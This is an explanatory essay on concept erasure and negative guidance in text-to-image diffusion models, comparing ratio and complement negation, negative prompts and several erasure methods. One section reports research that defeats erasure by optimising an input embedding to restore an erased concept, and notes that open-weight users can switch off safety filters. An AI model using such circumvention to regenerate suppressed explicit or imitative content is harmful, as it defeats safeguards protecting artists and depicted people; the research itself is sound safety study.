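# Is steering a generator away from a concept the same as removing it?

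## How does an image generator represent a concept, and what would removing it mean?

Concept erasure is the attempt to stop a trained image generator from producing one kind of content, such as an object, an artist's style or a person's face, while preserving its ability to produce everything else. The generators discussed here are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Engineers can push each picture away from the concept during generation without changing the model, or they can alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the push becomes part of the model.

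Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, set out to remove concepts by changing a model's weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), briefly retrains Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, later used ESD to erase churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 images from the prompt "A photo of a church" and ran an image classifier on them. The classifier recognised a church in 79.6% of the original model's images and in 0.8% of the retrained model's.

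The two percentages could mean that the model has lost the ability to draw a church, or only that the word "church" no longer leads to one. They also come from a single training run. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test, the rate fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and their examples still show churches, but without crosses. The two groups trained separate models and worded the prompt slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap.

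### From noise to a picture

Training starts with a real picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

When α is close to 1, the picture is almost intact, and when α is close to 0, only static is left. The network receives the noisy picture z and the noise level, and predicts the noise that was added. Training penalises the squared difference between this noise prediction and the true noise ε. Many pictures could have produced the same z, so the best prediction is the average of the noise over all of them, weighted by how probable each picture is. To predict the noise well, the network therefore has to learn something about which pictures are common.

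The sampler starts with pure noise. It uses the noise prediction to form a rough estimate of the finished picture, moves part of the way towards that estimate, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. The first estimates are blurry because they are averages over many possible pictures. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

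The noise prediction has a second reading, and most of the mathematics of erasure rests on it. The score of a picture is the gradient of its log-probability: the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable fastest. Take one fixed x. The noisy z then follows a bell curve centred on αx, and the gradient of its log-probability is −(z − αx)/σ², which is just −ε/σ. Averaging over every x that could lie behind z gives

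score(z) = −ε(z)/σ

where ε(z) is the ideal noise prediction. The noise prediction is therefore the score with its sign reversed and its length rescaled. Taking predicted noise out of a picture and moving it towards more probable pictures are the same operation.

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. These enter the denoising network through cross-attention, a mechanism that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) built into the kind of network Stable Diffusion uses. Each patch of the unfinished picture computes a query, each word supplies a key and a value, and the patch takes in a blend of the values, with most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) draws these weights as maps that link words such as "bear"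 and "bird" to regions of the picture.

Cross-attention is only part of what makes a concept appear. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt included the word, but self-attention layers, in which patches of the picture exchange information, contributed to the car's shape in both. A concept is therefore represented partly in the link from word to picture and partly in layers that help draw the object whether or not the prompt names it. An edit that cuts the link could leave those layers intact, so a model might no longer draw a church when prompted with "church" but still be able to draw one.

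### Guidance

The same network can predict noise with a prompt or without one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got both out of a single training run by replacing the prompt, at random, with an empty token. Write ε(z, c) for the conditional prediction, made with prompt c, and ε(z) for the unconditional one. Their method, classifier-free guidance, combines the two at every step of sampling:

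guided prediction = ε(z) + γ[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The first term moves z towards plausible pictures of any kind. The bracketed term is the change due to the prompt, and when c names a concept, it is the concept direction. The number γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at γ = 1 the sampler uses the plain conditional prediction. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference, which, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes, can make pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 when they measured image quality.

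Why should a difference between two noise predictions point towards a concept? By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy picture z matches prompt c is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z). Take logarithms, then gradients, and the right-hand side becomes the conditional score minus the unconditional one. In terms of noise predictions, the concept direction equals −σ times the gradient of log p(c|z). The network thus doubles as a classifier that nobody trained separately, and guidance follows this classifier uphill. At each noise level the guided prediction corresponds to the distribution

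p(z) · p(c|z)^γ

up to a constant: the model's ordinary distribution, multiplied by a power of the probability that the picture matches the prompt. Ho and Salimans attach a caveat. The identity holds for exact scores, and a trained network only approximates them. Nothing forces its outputs to be the gradient of any function, so in practice no classifier need exist that the guided prediction follows exactly.

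### Energy

Much of the work on erasure describes a distribution by its energy. An energy function E gives every picture x a number, and probability falls as that number rises:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum (strictly, the integral) of exp(−E(x)) over all pictures, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z for images is infeasible. But Z is the same for every picture, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient is the score, −∇E(x), which points downhill on the energy landscape. A diffusion model can therefore use the score without computing Z.

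Because probabilities sum to one, making some images less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a toy model draws only churches and barns, each with energy 0 and therefore probability one half. Raising the energy of churches by 2.2 lowers their share to about 10% and raises the share of barns to about 90%, even though the energy of barns hasn't changed. Further increases shrink the share of churches more, but no finite increase brings it to zero.

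Guidance can be described the same way. It adds a penalty of −γ log p(c|z) to the energy of each noisy image z. The penalty is zero if the image is certain to match the prompt c and large if it almost certainly doesn't. Erasing churches would instead require a penalty on images that match a prompt for churches.

### Three things "erased" can mean

The most modest claim is suppression, which means that the concept no longer appears under the inputs that someone trained on or tested. Much of the field uses a definition of this kind. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal by outputs, so that a prompt containing the concept must not yield a typical picture of it. This may be most of what a company needs if it runs a model on its own servers and worries about users who type an artist's name to get an imitation, or a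 celebrity's name to get a fake photograph, because suppression handles such plain requests. Suppression is sometimes also enough to comply with the law. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, cite a 2019 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which Google had to keep certain personal information out of its search results in the member states but did not necessarily have to delete it from storage.

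A model's failure to draw a concept is weak evidence that the concept has been removed from it. A model with an erased concept usually draws something else that is coherent. People tend to count this as success, because a model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) question whether this similarity shows removal, since a model that only steers around the concept would also produce a substitute. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that the usual measurements show suppression only for the prompts tested and leave open what the edited model can generate under other conditions.

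A stronger claim is that the output distribution has changed, so that pictures of the concept are now rare across all the prompts people use. The main reason to want this is explicit content, since nudity can appear in response to prompts that never mention it. Gandikota and colleagues tested for this change with a public set of 4,703 prompts, many of which contain no explicit words. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and in 134 of the erased model's. This is evidence of a shift beyond one forbidden word, but the result depends on the choice of prompts. A text-to-image model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so a claim about its overall distribution needs to specify how the prompts are chosen. Sampling also can't rule out rare images. Finding no churches in 500 images is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

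Removal matters once a model's weights are public. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users had the code and could easily switch it off. Gandikota and colleagues offered ESD as the remedy, a permanent change meant to hold even against users with access to the weights. Besides writing prompts, these users can feed the network vectors that correspond to no word, interfere with its internal activations, or train it further. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), researchers have paid limited attention to further training and mostly measure how well a method suppresses the target and how much it damages everything else.

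From here on, a concept counts as removed if the model is no better at producing it, or at relearning it, than a never-trained reference, meaning a model built the same way from data without the concept. Requiring that the model can never produce the concept would be too strict, because models can produce, or quickly learn, things they never saw. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a generator trained only on photographs, with no paintings, that could imitate an artist's style after a small amount of extra training on a few of the artist's works. If an erased model did the same, that would not show that the style had remained in its weights.

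By that standard the church model looks like a failure. Pham and colleagues kept its weights fixed and replaced the word "church" with an input they had optimised on example pictures. Churches came back in 87.4% of the images, more often than in the original model. They did not train a Stable Diffusion without churches to see how it would respond to the same treatment, but they did run two smaller checks. They trained one model on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero, and the optimised input worked worse for zeros on the model that had never seen one. On Stable Diffusion, the technique worked much better for film characters that appear many times in a large public image collection than for characters that hardly appear there. Both checks rest on example pictures rather than scores, but they suggest that the technique works less well for concepts a model has rarely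 or never seen. It is also hard to believe that a model with no churches in its training data would draw them more reliably than the original. The 0.8% is good evidence that churches were suppressed on the tested prompt, but the model very probably still contained the concept.

A model never trained on the concept is hard to use as a reference, partly because someone must decide what to leave out of its training data. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data held no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. It is therefore a poor reference for a model without the character, though a fair one for a model without the drawings. Anyone building a data set without churches would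 similarly have to decide whether to leave out city skylines and wedding photographs. Two training runs on identical data can also give noticeably different outputs, so a careful comparison would need several references. Training each one takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers retrained on data filtered to remove explicit images, took 150,000 hours on graphics processors.

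## What does "not this concept" mean as a probability distribution?

Engineers who want to keep an image generator from drawing churches, whether by steering each picture or retraining the model, first need to choose which probability distribution over pictures counts as "not churches". More than one distribution fits that description, and the two main proposals differ greatly in which other pictures become more common as churches become rarer.

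### And, or and not

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, turned "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic on probability distributions. They trained a separate energy model for each concept, such as "smiling" or "black hair", which gives low energy to pictures that show the concept. They then combined the trained models by three rules. Up to a constant:

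"c₁ and c₂": p(x|c₁) · p(x|c₂)

"c₁ or c₂": p(x|c₁) + p(x|c₂)

"c₂ but not c₁": p(x|c₂) / p(x|c₁)^α

A product is large only where both factors are large, and a sum is large where either term is. The ratio is large for pictures that are common among pictures of c₂ and rare among pictures of c₁, and the exponent α sets how much that rarity counts. "And" adds the two energies, while "not" subtracts α times the energy of the unwanted concept. "Or" is harder to handle because the constants Z, which are infeasible to compute, don't drop out of a sum. Du and colleagues assumed that the constants were equal, which their rough estimates supported.

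The rule for "not" always includes a second concept to keep. Without it, the rule would be 1/p(x|church), which favours whatever is least probable as a picture of a church, so coloured static would score higher than a photograph of a barn. If pixel values can range freely, 1/p(x|church) also adds up to infinity over all pictures, so no constant can turn it into a distribution. Du and colleagues note that this kind of negation leads to chaotic textures, which do lack the concept. The second concept, in the numerator, keeps the sampler among plausible pictures. It also determines which opposite applies, since "not alive" should give something dead rather than a stone.

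A second distribution doesn't guarantee a usable result, though. Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, divided one bell curve by a power of another, narrower one. With an exponent of 0.1, the result moved away from the narrower curve, as intended. With 0.5, it concentrated far out on the opposite side, where the first curve had little probability. The narrower curve falls towards zero faster, so the ratio can grow without limit in the tails. When a bell curve with variance v₁ is divided by a power of one with variance v₂, the ratio has a finite total only if the exponent is less than v₂/v₁. This is a problem for erasure because pictures of one concept normally vary less than pictures in general.

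Du and colleagues tested their rules on computer-rendered scenes with a central object. They trained one energy model for the object's position and another for its colour, generated scenes, and used a classifier to check whether the object had the position and colour they specified.

| Rule | Position matched | Colour matched |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 98.4% | 20.1% |
| Position and colour | 80.1% | 81.3% |
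| Position, not colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |
| Colour only | 12.8% | 99.7% |
| Colour, not position | 3.3% | 97.1% |

When only the position was specified, the object had the unwanted colour 20.1% of the time, about what chance would give with five colours. Negating that colour reduced this to 9.6%, so it still appeared in about one scene in ten, and the object ended up in the right place less often. The exponent was only 0.01. A larger one would presumably have suppressed the colour further, at a growing risk of implausible pictures. Combining negations worked better. With the position specified and four colours negated at once, the object had the fifth colour 98.2% of the time.

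### The same rule for diffusion models

A diffusion model has no separate energy function for each concept, but its noise predictions can be used instead. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a rule for "c but not n", where c is the wanted concept and n the unwanted one.

Start with Bayes' rule: the distribution of pictures that match c and not n is proportional to p(x) times the probability that x matches c and not n. Now assume that the concepts are conditionally independent given the picture: once x is known, learning that it matches one concept reveals nothing about whether it matches the other. The joint probability then splits into a product:

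p(x) · p(c|x) · p(not n|x)

Next, replace p(not n|x) with 1/p(n|x). As in ordinary guidance, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), and likewise for n, so the result is

p(x) · p(x|c) / p(x|n)

Finally, take logarithms and gradients, which turn products into sums and ratios into differences. In terms of noise predictions, with a number w for the strength,

guided prediction = ε(z) + w[ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

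The bracket equals the concept direction for c minus the concept direction for n, since the unconditional predictions cancel. The sampler moves the picture towards one concept and away from the other, using a single network and no new training. Liu and colleagues used the rule on faces, where "glasses" combined with "not male" gave women wearing glasses. They also kept the requirement of a second concept, pointing out that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" but could equally be random noise.

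The independence assumption is mostly harmless for a finished picture, since anyone can see whether the picture matches each concept, but it is riskier while the picture is still half noise. If most churches in the training photographs stand under blue skies, then a blur that might be a church probably has a blue sky too, and pushing the picture away from churches may also push it away from blue skies. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested the assumption with coloured handwritten digits, using a model trained on data in which every combination of digit and colour appeared, but some more often than others. When asked for a combination directly, the model drew the right digit in the right colour 99.98% of the time. When its separate predictions for digit and colour were combined by the "and" rule, the figure fell to 86.1%. The "and" rule reached 98.2% when all combinations were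 equally common in the training data, so most of the drop came from correlations the model had learned from uneven data. The test concerned "and", but "not" relies on the same assumption.

Replacing p(not n|x) with 1/p(n|x) is harder to justify. Gaudi and colleagues call it an approximation, but it is a loose one. If two pictures have a 5% and a 0.1% chance of matching n, their chances of not matching it are 95% and 99.9%, which are nearly the same, while 1/p(n|x) is 20 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both expressions fall as p(n|x) rises, but the reciprocal is 50 times larger for the second picture even though both pictures almost certainly don't show the concept.

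### Ratio or complement

The difference is easiest to see without a wanted concept. Let c now be the unwanted one. Ratio negation divides the model's distribution by a power of the probability that a picture shows c:

p(x) / p(c|x)^η

Complement negation multiplies it by the probability that the picture does not show c:

p(x) · [1 − p(c|x)]

Both hold up to a constant. ESD, which erased churches in the experiment above, takes its training target from the ratio.

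By Bayes' rule, complement negation is p(x|not c), the distribution of the model's pictures that don't show the concept. You can sample from it by generating pictures as usual and discarding each with probability p(c|x). Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, approximated it in nearly this way for café scenes that didn't look like a Van Gogh. They generated 8,192 images and kept the 2,048 that a style detector rated least like one. As Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, the total weighted probability is always finite because the weight 1 − p(c|x), the probability of keeping a picture, never exceeds one.

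Ratio negation does not correspond to any such filter. A probability is at most one, so the weight 1/p(c|x)^η is at least one, and it has no upper limit. Before normalisation, a picture that certainly shows the concept keeps its original probability, while the probability of every other picture is multiplied by more than one. The concept becomes rare only because other pictures gain so much, and those with the smallest p(c|x) gain the most.

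Suppose a model draws dogs, cats and landscapes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the unwanted concept is "dog". A picture of a dog has a 0.98 probability of counting as one. Cats look a little like dogs, so a picture of a cat gets 0.05, and a landscape gets 0.001. With η = 1, the ratio produces weights of 0.2/0.98 ≈ 0.204 for dogs, 0.3/0.05 = 6 for cats and 0.5/0.001 = 500 for landscapes. The complement produces 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and 0.5 × 0.999 ≈ 0.4995. Dividing by the totals gives the new probabilities:

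| | Dogs | Cats | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, η = 1 | 0.0004 | 0.012 | 0.988 |
| Complement | 0.005 | 0.361 | 0.633 |
| Complement with the weight squared | 0.0001 | 0.352 | 0.648 |

The ratio nearly eliminates cats, even though they aren't the concept being removed. Their probability of 0.05 is fifty times the landscapes' 0.001, so landscapes gain fifty times as much as cats. The result also depends heavily on the landscapes' probability, which is hard to estimate. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.001, cats would make up about 11% of the pictures under the ratio instead of 1%, while the complement would barely change.

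Getting rid of the dogs doesn't require losing the cats. The ratio leaves fewer dogs than the complement does, but Takagi and Sugiyama make the complement stricter by raising its weight to a power λ. With λ = 2, shown in the last row of the table, dogs are rarer than under the ratio, while cats keep about 35%.

Real images show a similar pattern. In *ContrastiveCFG*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) picked 100 pairs of look-alike classes, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies, from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They steered a generator towards one class in each pair and away from the other. Ratio negation avoided the unwanted class in 99.96% of images, but a classifier recognised the wanted class in only 49.6%. With an estimated version of complement negation, the figures were 98.9% and 83.1%. In a text-to-image example, ratio negation of "strawberries" removed every red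 fruit.

Takagi and Sugiyama measured the distortion in a small artificial problem where they could compute the right answer. Their data formed twelve clusters, three of them unwanted. Without steering, samples had an average probability of 0.253 of belonging to an unwanted cluster, and their distance from the target distribution was 3.6. Ratio negation with η = 1 lowered that probability to 0.018 but increased the distance to 20.5. The comparison favours the complement, because they took p(x|not c) as the target.

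### Why anyone uses the ratio

If the complement matches the ordinary meaning of "not" so much better, why do so many methods use the ratio? The main reason is that a diffusion model makes the ratio easy. Its noise prediction is

ε(z) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

which is ordinary guidance with the sign reversed, and it requires only the concept direction. For the complement, the chain rule gives

ε(z) − [p(c|z) / (1 − p(c|z))] · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

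The direction is the same, but its multiplier is the odds that the picture shows the concept instead of the fixed number η. With the example's probabilities, the multiplier would be 49 for a dog, 0.05 for a cat and 0.001 for a landscape. A sampler that follows this formula steers strongly away from the concept when a dog is emerging and otherwise barely changes the picture. This is the idea behind Koulischer and colleagues' dynamic guidance.

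To use the complement, the sampler needs the value of p(c|z), but the network supplies only the gradient of its logarithm. Halving p(c|z) everywhere leaves that gradient unchanged. It also leaves the ratio unchanged, since a constant factor disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But it can change the complement a lot. In the example, halving every p(dog|x) would raise the share of dogs from 0.5% to about 11%. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes this as an unavoidable ambiguity in any estimate of the probability. The operator "or" has a related problem because it requires a sum. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains that noise predictions are enough for products and ratios but not for sums. It adds that even for products, combining noise predictions at each step does not sample exactly from the intended distribution.

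The complement also has a weakness when concepts overlap. It removes a picture reliably only if p(c|x) is close to one, and with text prompts it may not be, even for pictures that plainly show the concept. A photograph of a dog in a park could be captioned "dog", "a sunny afternoon" or "park". If p(c|x) means the probability of the caption "dog", it may be well below one, and the complement will keep many pictures of dogs. Chang and colleagues observed this in their text-to-image examples, where the estimated complement failed to remove a cane. Defining p(c|x) as the probability that a dog is visible would solve the problem in theory, but a model trained on captions doesn't provide that probability directly.

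Garipov and colleagues offer a third reading, which they call contrast, defined as p₁(x)²/(p₁(x) + p₂(x)), where p₁ is the distribution to keep and p₂ the one to avoid. It equals p₁ multiplied by the probability that a picture came from p₁ rather than p₂, if both were equally likely sources. This weight also lies between zero and one, so contrast always gives a valid distribution. But it too requires more than the two scores, and they train a classifier to supply the rest.

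### Does "not c" presuppose c?

These formulas suggest two arguments that negation can never remove a concept. The simpler one goes like this:

1. To compute either negation for a picture, a system needs p(c|x) or its gradient.
2. Whatever supplies these is a model of c.
3. Therefore a system that produces "not c" contains a model of c.

Steering toward or away from a concept c requires a model of c. Liu and colleagues found that they could not compose prompts about a "person" with GLIDE, an image generator whose training had kept it from producing people. A network that hasn't learned what a person looks like has no useful concept direction for "person" to add or subtract.

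However, the model of c doesn't have to be part of the generator. To remove one class of images, Koulischer and colleagues steered a general model with a second model trained only on the unwanted class. Takagi and Sugiyama showed that a classifier can be enough, even though it can't generate images. To keep a generator from drawing aeroplanes, they used 200 example pictures to train a simple classifier on the generator's internal features during sampling.

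In both cases the general model could still generate the unwanted class, since otherwise there would have been nothing to steer away from. So the conclusion is right for steering. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch off the subtraction gets the concept back, which is a more direct reason for the conclusion than the formula.

Making a "not c" distribution takes a model of c, but a retrained generator need not contain one. Suppose someone removes every picture of a dog from a data set by hand and trains a new generator on the rest. If the sorting and the training were perfect, the generator would produce p(x|not dog), which is exactly complement negation. The person sorting had to know what a dog is, but the generator had no dog pictures in its training data, so it is a never-trained reference. A frozen copy of the original model could similarly supply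 the concept direction during retraining and then be discarded.

### Can one undo the reweighting?

The other argument concerns what negation does to probabilities:

1. For every picture, p(c|x) lies strictly between zero and one.
2. Both negations then multiply p(x) by a positive, finite weight, so no possible picture becomes impossible.
3. Anyone who knows the weights can divide them out and get the original distribution back.
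4. Therefore negation hides the concept without removing it.

The probability p(c|x) stays strictly between zero and one for noisy pictures, as long as the model can draw both dogs and other things, but it may reach zero or one for a finished picture. Gaussian noise can turn any picture into any other with some tiny probability, so a noisy picture could have come from a picture of a dog or of something else. If a finished picture certainly shows a dog, then p(dog|x) = 1 and the complement gives it probability zero, which no division can make positive. The ratio never removes a picture this way, because its weights are at least one. Takagi and Sugiyama assume that p(c|x) stays away from both extremes, which they need to prove that their sampler converges to its target.

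The arithmetic is correct where the assumption holds. In the example, about one picture in 200 is a dog under the complement, and about one in 2,500 is under the ratio. Dividing the complement's weighted values (0.004, 0.285 and 0.4995) by their weights (0.02, 0.95 and 0.999) gives back the original 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

But a probability above zero is weak evidence that a model still has a concept. An energy model gives a positive probability to every picture with finite energy, so even a reference model trained without any pictures of churches gives them some probability. We should instead ask how small the probability is and how much work it takes to raise it.

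Dividing out the weights also requires knowledge of the concept, in this case a dog classifier, because the weight 0.02 comes from p(dog|x) = 0.98. The classifier must also be accurate. If it gave 0.97 instead of 0.98, the reconstruction would contain 14% dogs instead of 20%. As dogs become rarer, the method relies on fewer examples and larger corrections. Garipov and colleagues show a related limit for their contrast operator. One can rebuild the original distribution p₁ by mixing the contrast with a second distribution, but someone who has only the contrast lacks this second distribution. It is proportional to p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂) and favours pictures that are probable under both p₁ and p₂.

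A model that matched the ratio exactly, or the complement under the stated assumption, would still generate the concept occasionally, so training towards either target does not require the model to lose the concept completely. This argument is only about the target, and we can't tell from it how a network comes close to that target.

A distribution specifies how often each picture appears, and very different networks can produce the same distribution. The generator trained on hand-sorted pictures might produce p(x|not dog) for every ordinary prompt, and so might one that learned to draw dogs and was then retrained to avoid them. The two could still respond differently to an input vector that matches no word, or to a few rounds of further training on pictures of dogs, and removal is defined by those responses. Retraining also fits the target distribution only approximately, and only for the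 prompts and noisy pictures it uses. It might only cut the link from the word "dog", or it might damage the layers that draw dogs, perhaps along with the ones that draw cats. Either change would make dogs rare, which is all the target distribution requires.

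## How does negative guidance work while an image is being generated?

To keep a concept out of a picture, a sampler gets an extra noise prediction at each step, using the unwanted concept as the prompt, and moves the picture away from that prediction. Many image generators offer this as a second text box for a "negative prompt". Putting the exclusion in the ordinary prompt works badly because the text encoder handles words like "without" poorly. According to Koulischer and colleagues, asking Stable Diffusion for a gentleman from the 1800s without a mustache almost always produces a man with one.

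### Two formulas

Let c be the wanted prompt and n the unwanted one. The more literal formula adds ordinary guidance towards c and subtracts the concept direction for n, with a separate scale η:

ε(z) + γ[ε(z, c) − ε(z)] − η[ε(z, n) − ε(z)]

The usual negative prompt works differently. It takes the formula for ordinary guidance and puts the prediction for n where the unconditional prediction used to be:

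ε(z, n) + γ[ε(z, c) − ε(z, n)]

This needs two predictions per step instead of three, so it takes no more computation than ordinary guidance. Multiplying out the brackets shows it is a special case of the first formula, with η = γ − 1. At the common setting of γ = 7.5, the sampler moves towards c with a scale of 7.5 and away from n with a scale of 6.5. At γ = 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

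If someone types "church" into both the prompt and negative prompt boxes, the two predictions in the bracket are identical and cancel. This leaves ε(z, n), which equals ε(z, c), so the model draws a church, as in ordinary conditional generation at a scale of 1. Under the first formula with η = γ, the same two prompts would give unconditional pictures of any kind, which could still include churches.

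Partial overlap between the prompts matters more in practice. Takagi and Sugiyama tried both formulas on their café scene, and their unwanted prompt was the café prompt with "in the style of Van Gogh" added. The first formula didn't reduce the style, because the guidance towards the café, at 7.5, overwhelmed the push away from Van Gogh. The negative prompt did reduce it, but the pictures came out distorted and with washed-out colours. Both prompts describe the café, so most of the guidance towards it cancels, while the push away from the style keeps nearly its full strength. This probably explains part of the result.

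### A fixed push is strongest in the wrong place

Both formulas are forms of ratio negation with a fixed scale. To see why the fixed scale is a problem, suppose that every picture is a single number. Half of the pictures follow a bell curve with variance 1 around −2, which is the unwanted concept, and the other half follow the same curve around 2. Subtracting the concept direction with η = 1 pushes samples to the right. At −2, where the push should be strongest, its strength is only about 0.001, because the concept's probability there is so close to 1 that a small move barely changes its logarithm. The strength rises to 4 at 2, where the samples were already fine. Under the resulting ratio, nearly all the probability lies around 6, where the original model produces almost nothing.

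Koulischer and colleagues tested this with several bell curves on a line, one of them unwanted. Constant negative guidance completely failed to reproduce the distribution of the others. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from a one-dimensional test, since real images don't form a few well-separated clusters and negative prompts are useful in practice. But constant guidance also did visible harm when they used Stable Diffusion 2 to generate images. They gave it a prompt for a medieval feast and the irrelevant negative prompt "Kids playing football". In one example, constant guidance removed every person from the hall, probably because of the word "kids".

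### Pushing only where the concept appears

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to limit the push to the parts of a picture that need it. It gives every number in the unfinished picture its own guidance scale. Koulischer and colleagues restate the rule as follows, where d is the prediction for the user's prompt minus the prediction for the unwanted concept, at one position:

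- If d is below a threshold, the scale is λ₀ · min(1, s|d|).
- Otherwise the scale is zero.

The idea is that the two predictions nearly agree where the picture is turning into the unwanted concept. If a prompt for a beach scene is producing a naked figure, the sampler should change the figure and leave the sea alone. The constant s sets how quickly the push reaches its maximum, λ₀. With s = 100, which Koulischer and colleagues used for small images, a difference of 0.01 is enough to reach it. The rule only roughly follows this idea, because it compares the signed value of d, not its size, with the threshold. A large negative difference therefore also switches the push on, even though the predictions disagree.

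The method can also start some steps into generation, so that the broad layout of the picture settles first. A momentum term keeps the push going for a while after the predictions move apart.

If the threshold is too low, unwanted images get through, and if it is very high, every position gets the push and the method becomes constant negative guidance. When Koulischer and colleagues removed aeroplanes from a generator of small images, the method with a low threshold gave better image quality than the other methods they compared, but only at settings that left many aeroplanes. Aeroplanes fell from about 10% of the images to 3%. The researchers suggest that quality was better because the local push can remove a detail without redrawing the whole picture.

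### Few-step models and internal activations

Negative prompts often fail on generators that need only a few steps instead of fifty or more. Developers usually train these generators to run without guidance, which is equivalent to γ = 1, where a negative prompt has no effect. Raising γ doesn't help much, because the predictions for the two prompts can differ greatly when each step is so large, and few steps remain to correct the errors caused by subtracting one from the other.

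Normalized Attention Guidance (2025) does the subtraction inside the network instead. It computes the output of the attention layers for the positive and negative prompts and moves the positive output away from the negative one. It then shrinks the result if it has grown too large and blends it with the original positive output. This makes negative prompts work again in many few-step models, although Takagi and Sugiyama note that such stabilising tricks suit particular applications or network designs.

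CASteer (2025) also works on internal activations, but it doesn't need a negative prompt at each step. It first runs the model on prompts with and without a concept. The average difference in each cross-attention layer's outputs gives a steering vector for that layer. During generation, the method measures how far each patch's activation points along the vector, and subtracts that component if the concept seems to be present. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, it can leave other regions mostly unchanged. Neither method aims at a stated probability distribution, so it is hard to define a perfect result.

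### Making the push depend on the probability

Koulischer and colleagues' Dynamic Negative Guidance does start from a stated target, complement negation. Write p for p(n|z), the probability that the noisy picture z will turn into the unwanted concept. The odds p/(1 − p), which multiply the concept direction, come from the gradient of the logarithm of the complement's weight:

∇log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] · ∇log p

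The last factor is the concept direction up to a constant. The multiplier is about 0.01 when p = 0.01, 1 when p = 0.5, and 19 when p = 0.95. In the example on a line, the multiplier reverses the pattern of the fixed push, so the strength is now 4 at −2 and about 0.001 at 2.

To use this, the sampler has to know p. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it from the path that the picture has taken. At each step, the unconditional prediction and the prediction for n each imply a bell curve for the next noisy picture, with centres μ and μₙ and the same variance s². Once the sampler has drawn the next picture z′, Bayes' rule updates the estimate:

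log p(new) = log p(old) + (‖z′ − μ‖² − ‖z′ − μₙ‖²) / 2s²

If z′ is closer to μₙ, the concept becomes more probable. The guidance step already computes both predictions, so the update adds almost no computation.

However, p can fall to almost zero too early, because evidence against the concept changes it much more than evidence for the concept does. An unconditional model can denoise any picture reasonably well, but a model of cats makes very poor predictions for a truck. To counter this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Koulischer and colleagues shrank each change to a fifth and added a small constant in favour of the concept. They also multiplied the whole push by about 5. With these changes, the sampler no longer follows the formula for the complement.

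Their tests support the method, more strongly in the simple cases than in the realistic ones. On the line, where they could compute p exactly, dynamic guidance away from the unwanted bell curve gave the same result as ordinary guidance towards the others. They also tracked the estimated p in 100,000 samples generated without guidance. Its average stayed close to the true value, both for samples that ended in the unwanted region and for those that didn't.

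The researchers removed one class at a time from a general image model, using the handwritten digits 0 to 3 from MNIST and aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats from CIFAR-10. They counted how many unwanted images remained, checked whether the other classes stayed equally common, and measured image quality. When they tuned each method to leave very few unwanted images, dynamic guidance beat constant guidance and Safe Latent Diffusion on both class balance and quality for all eight classes. It still distorted the balance somewhat. After they removed zeros, the model drew too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a zero, and too few 2s and 5s. Ratio negation distorts the balance in the same direction.

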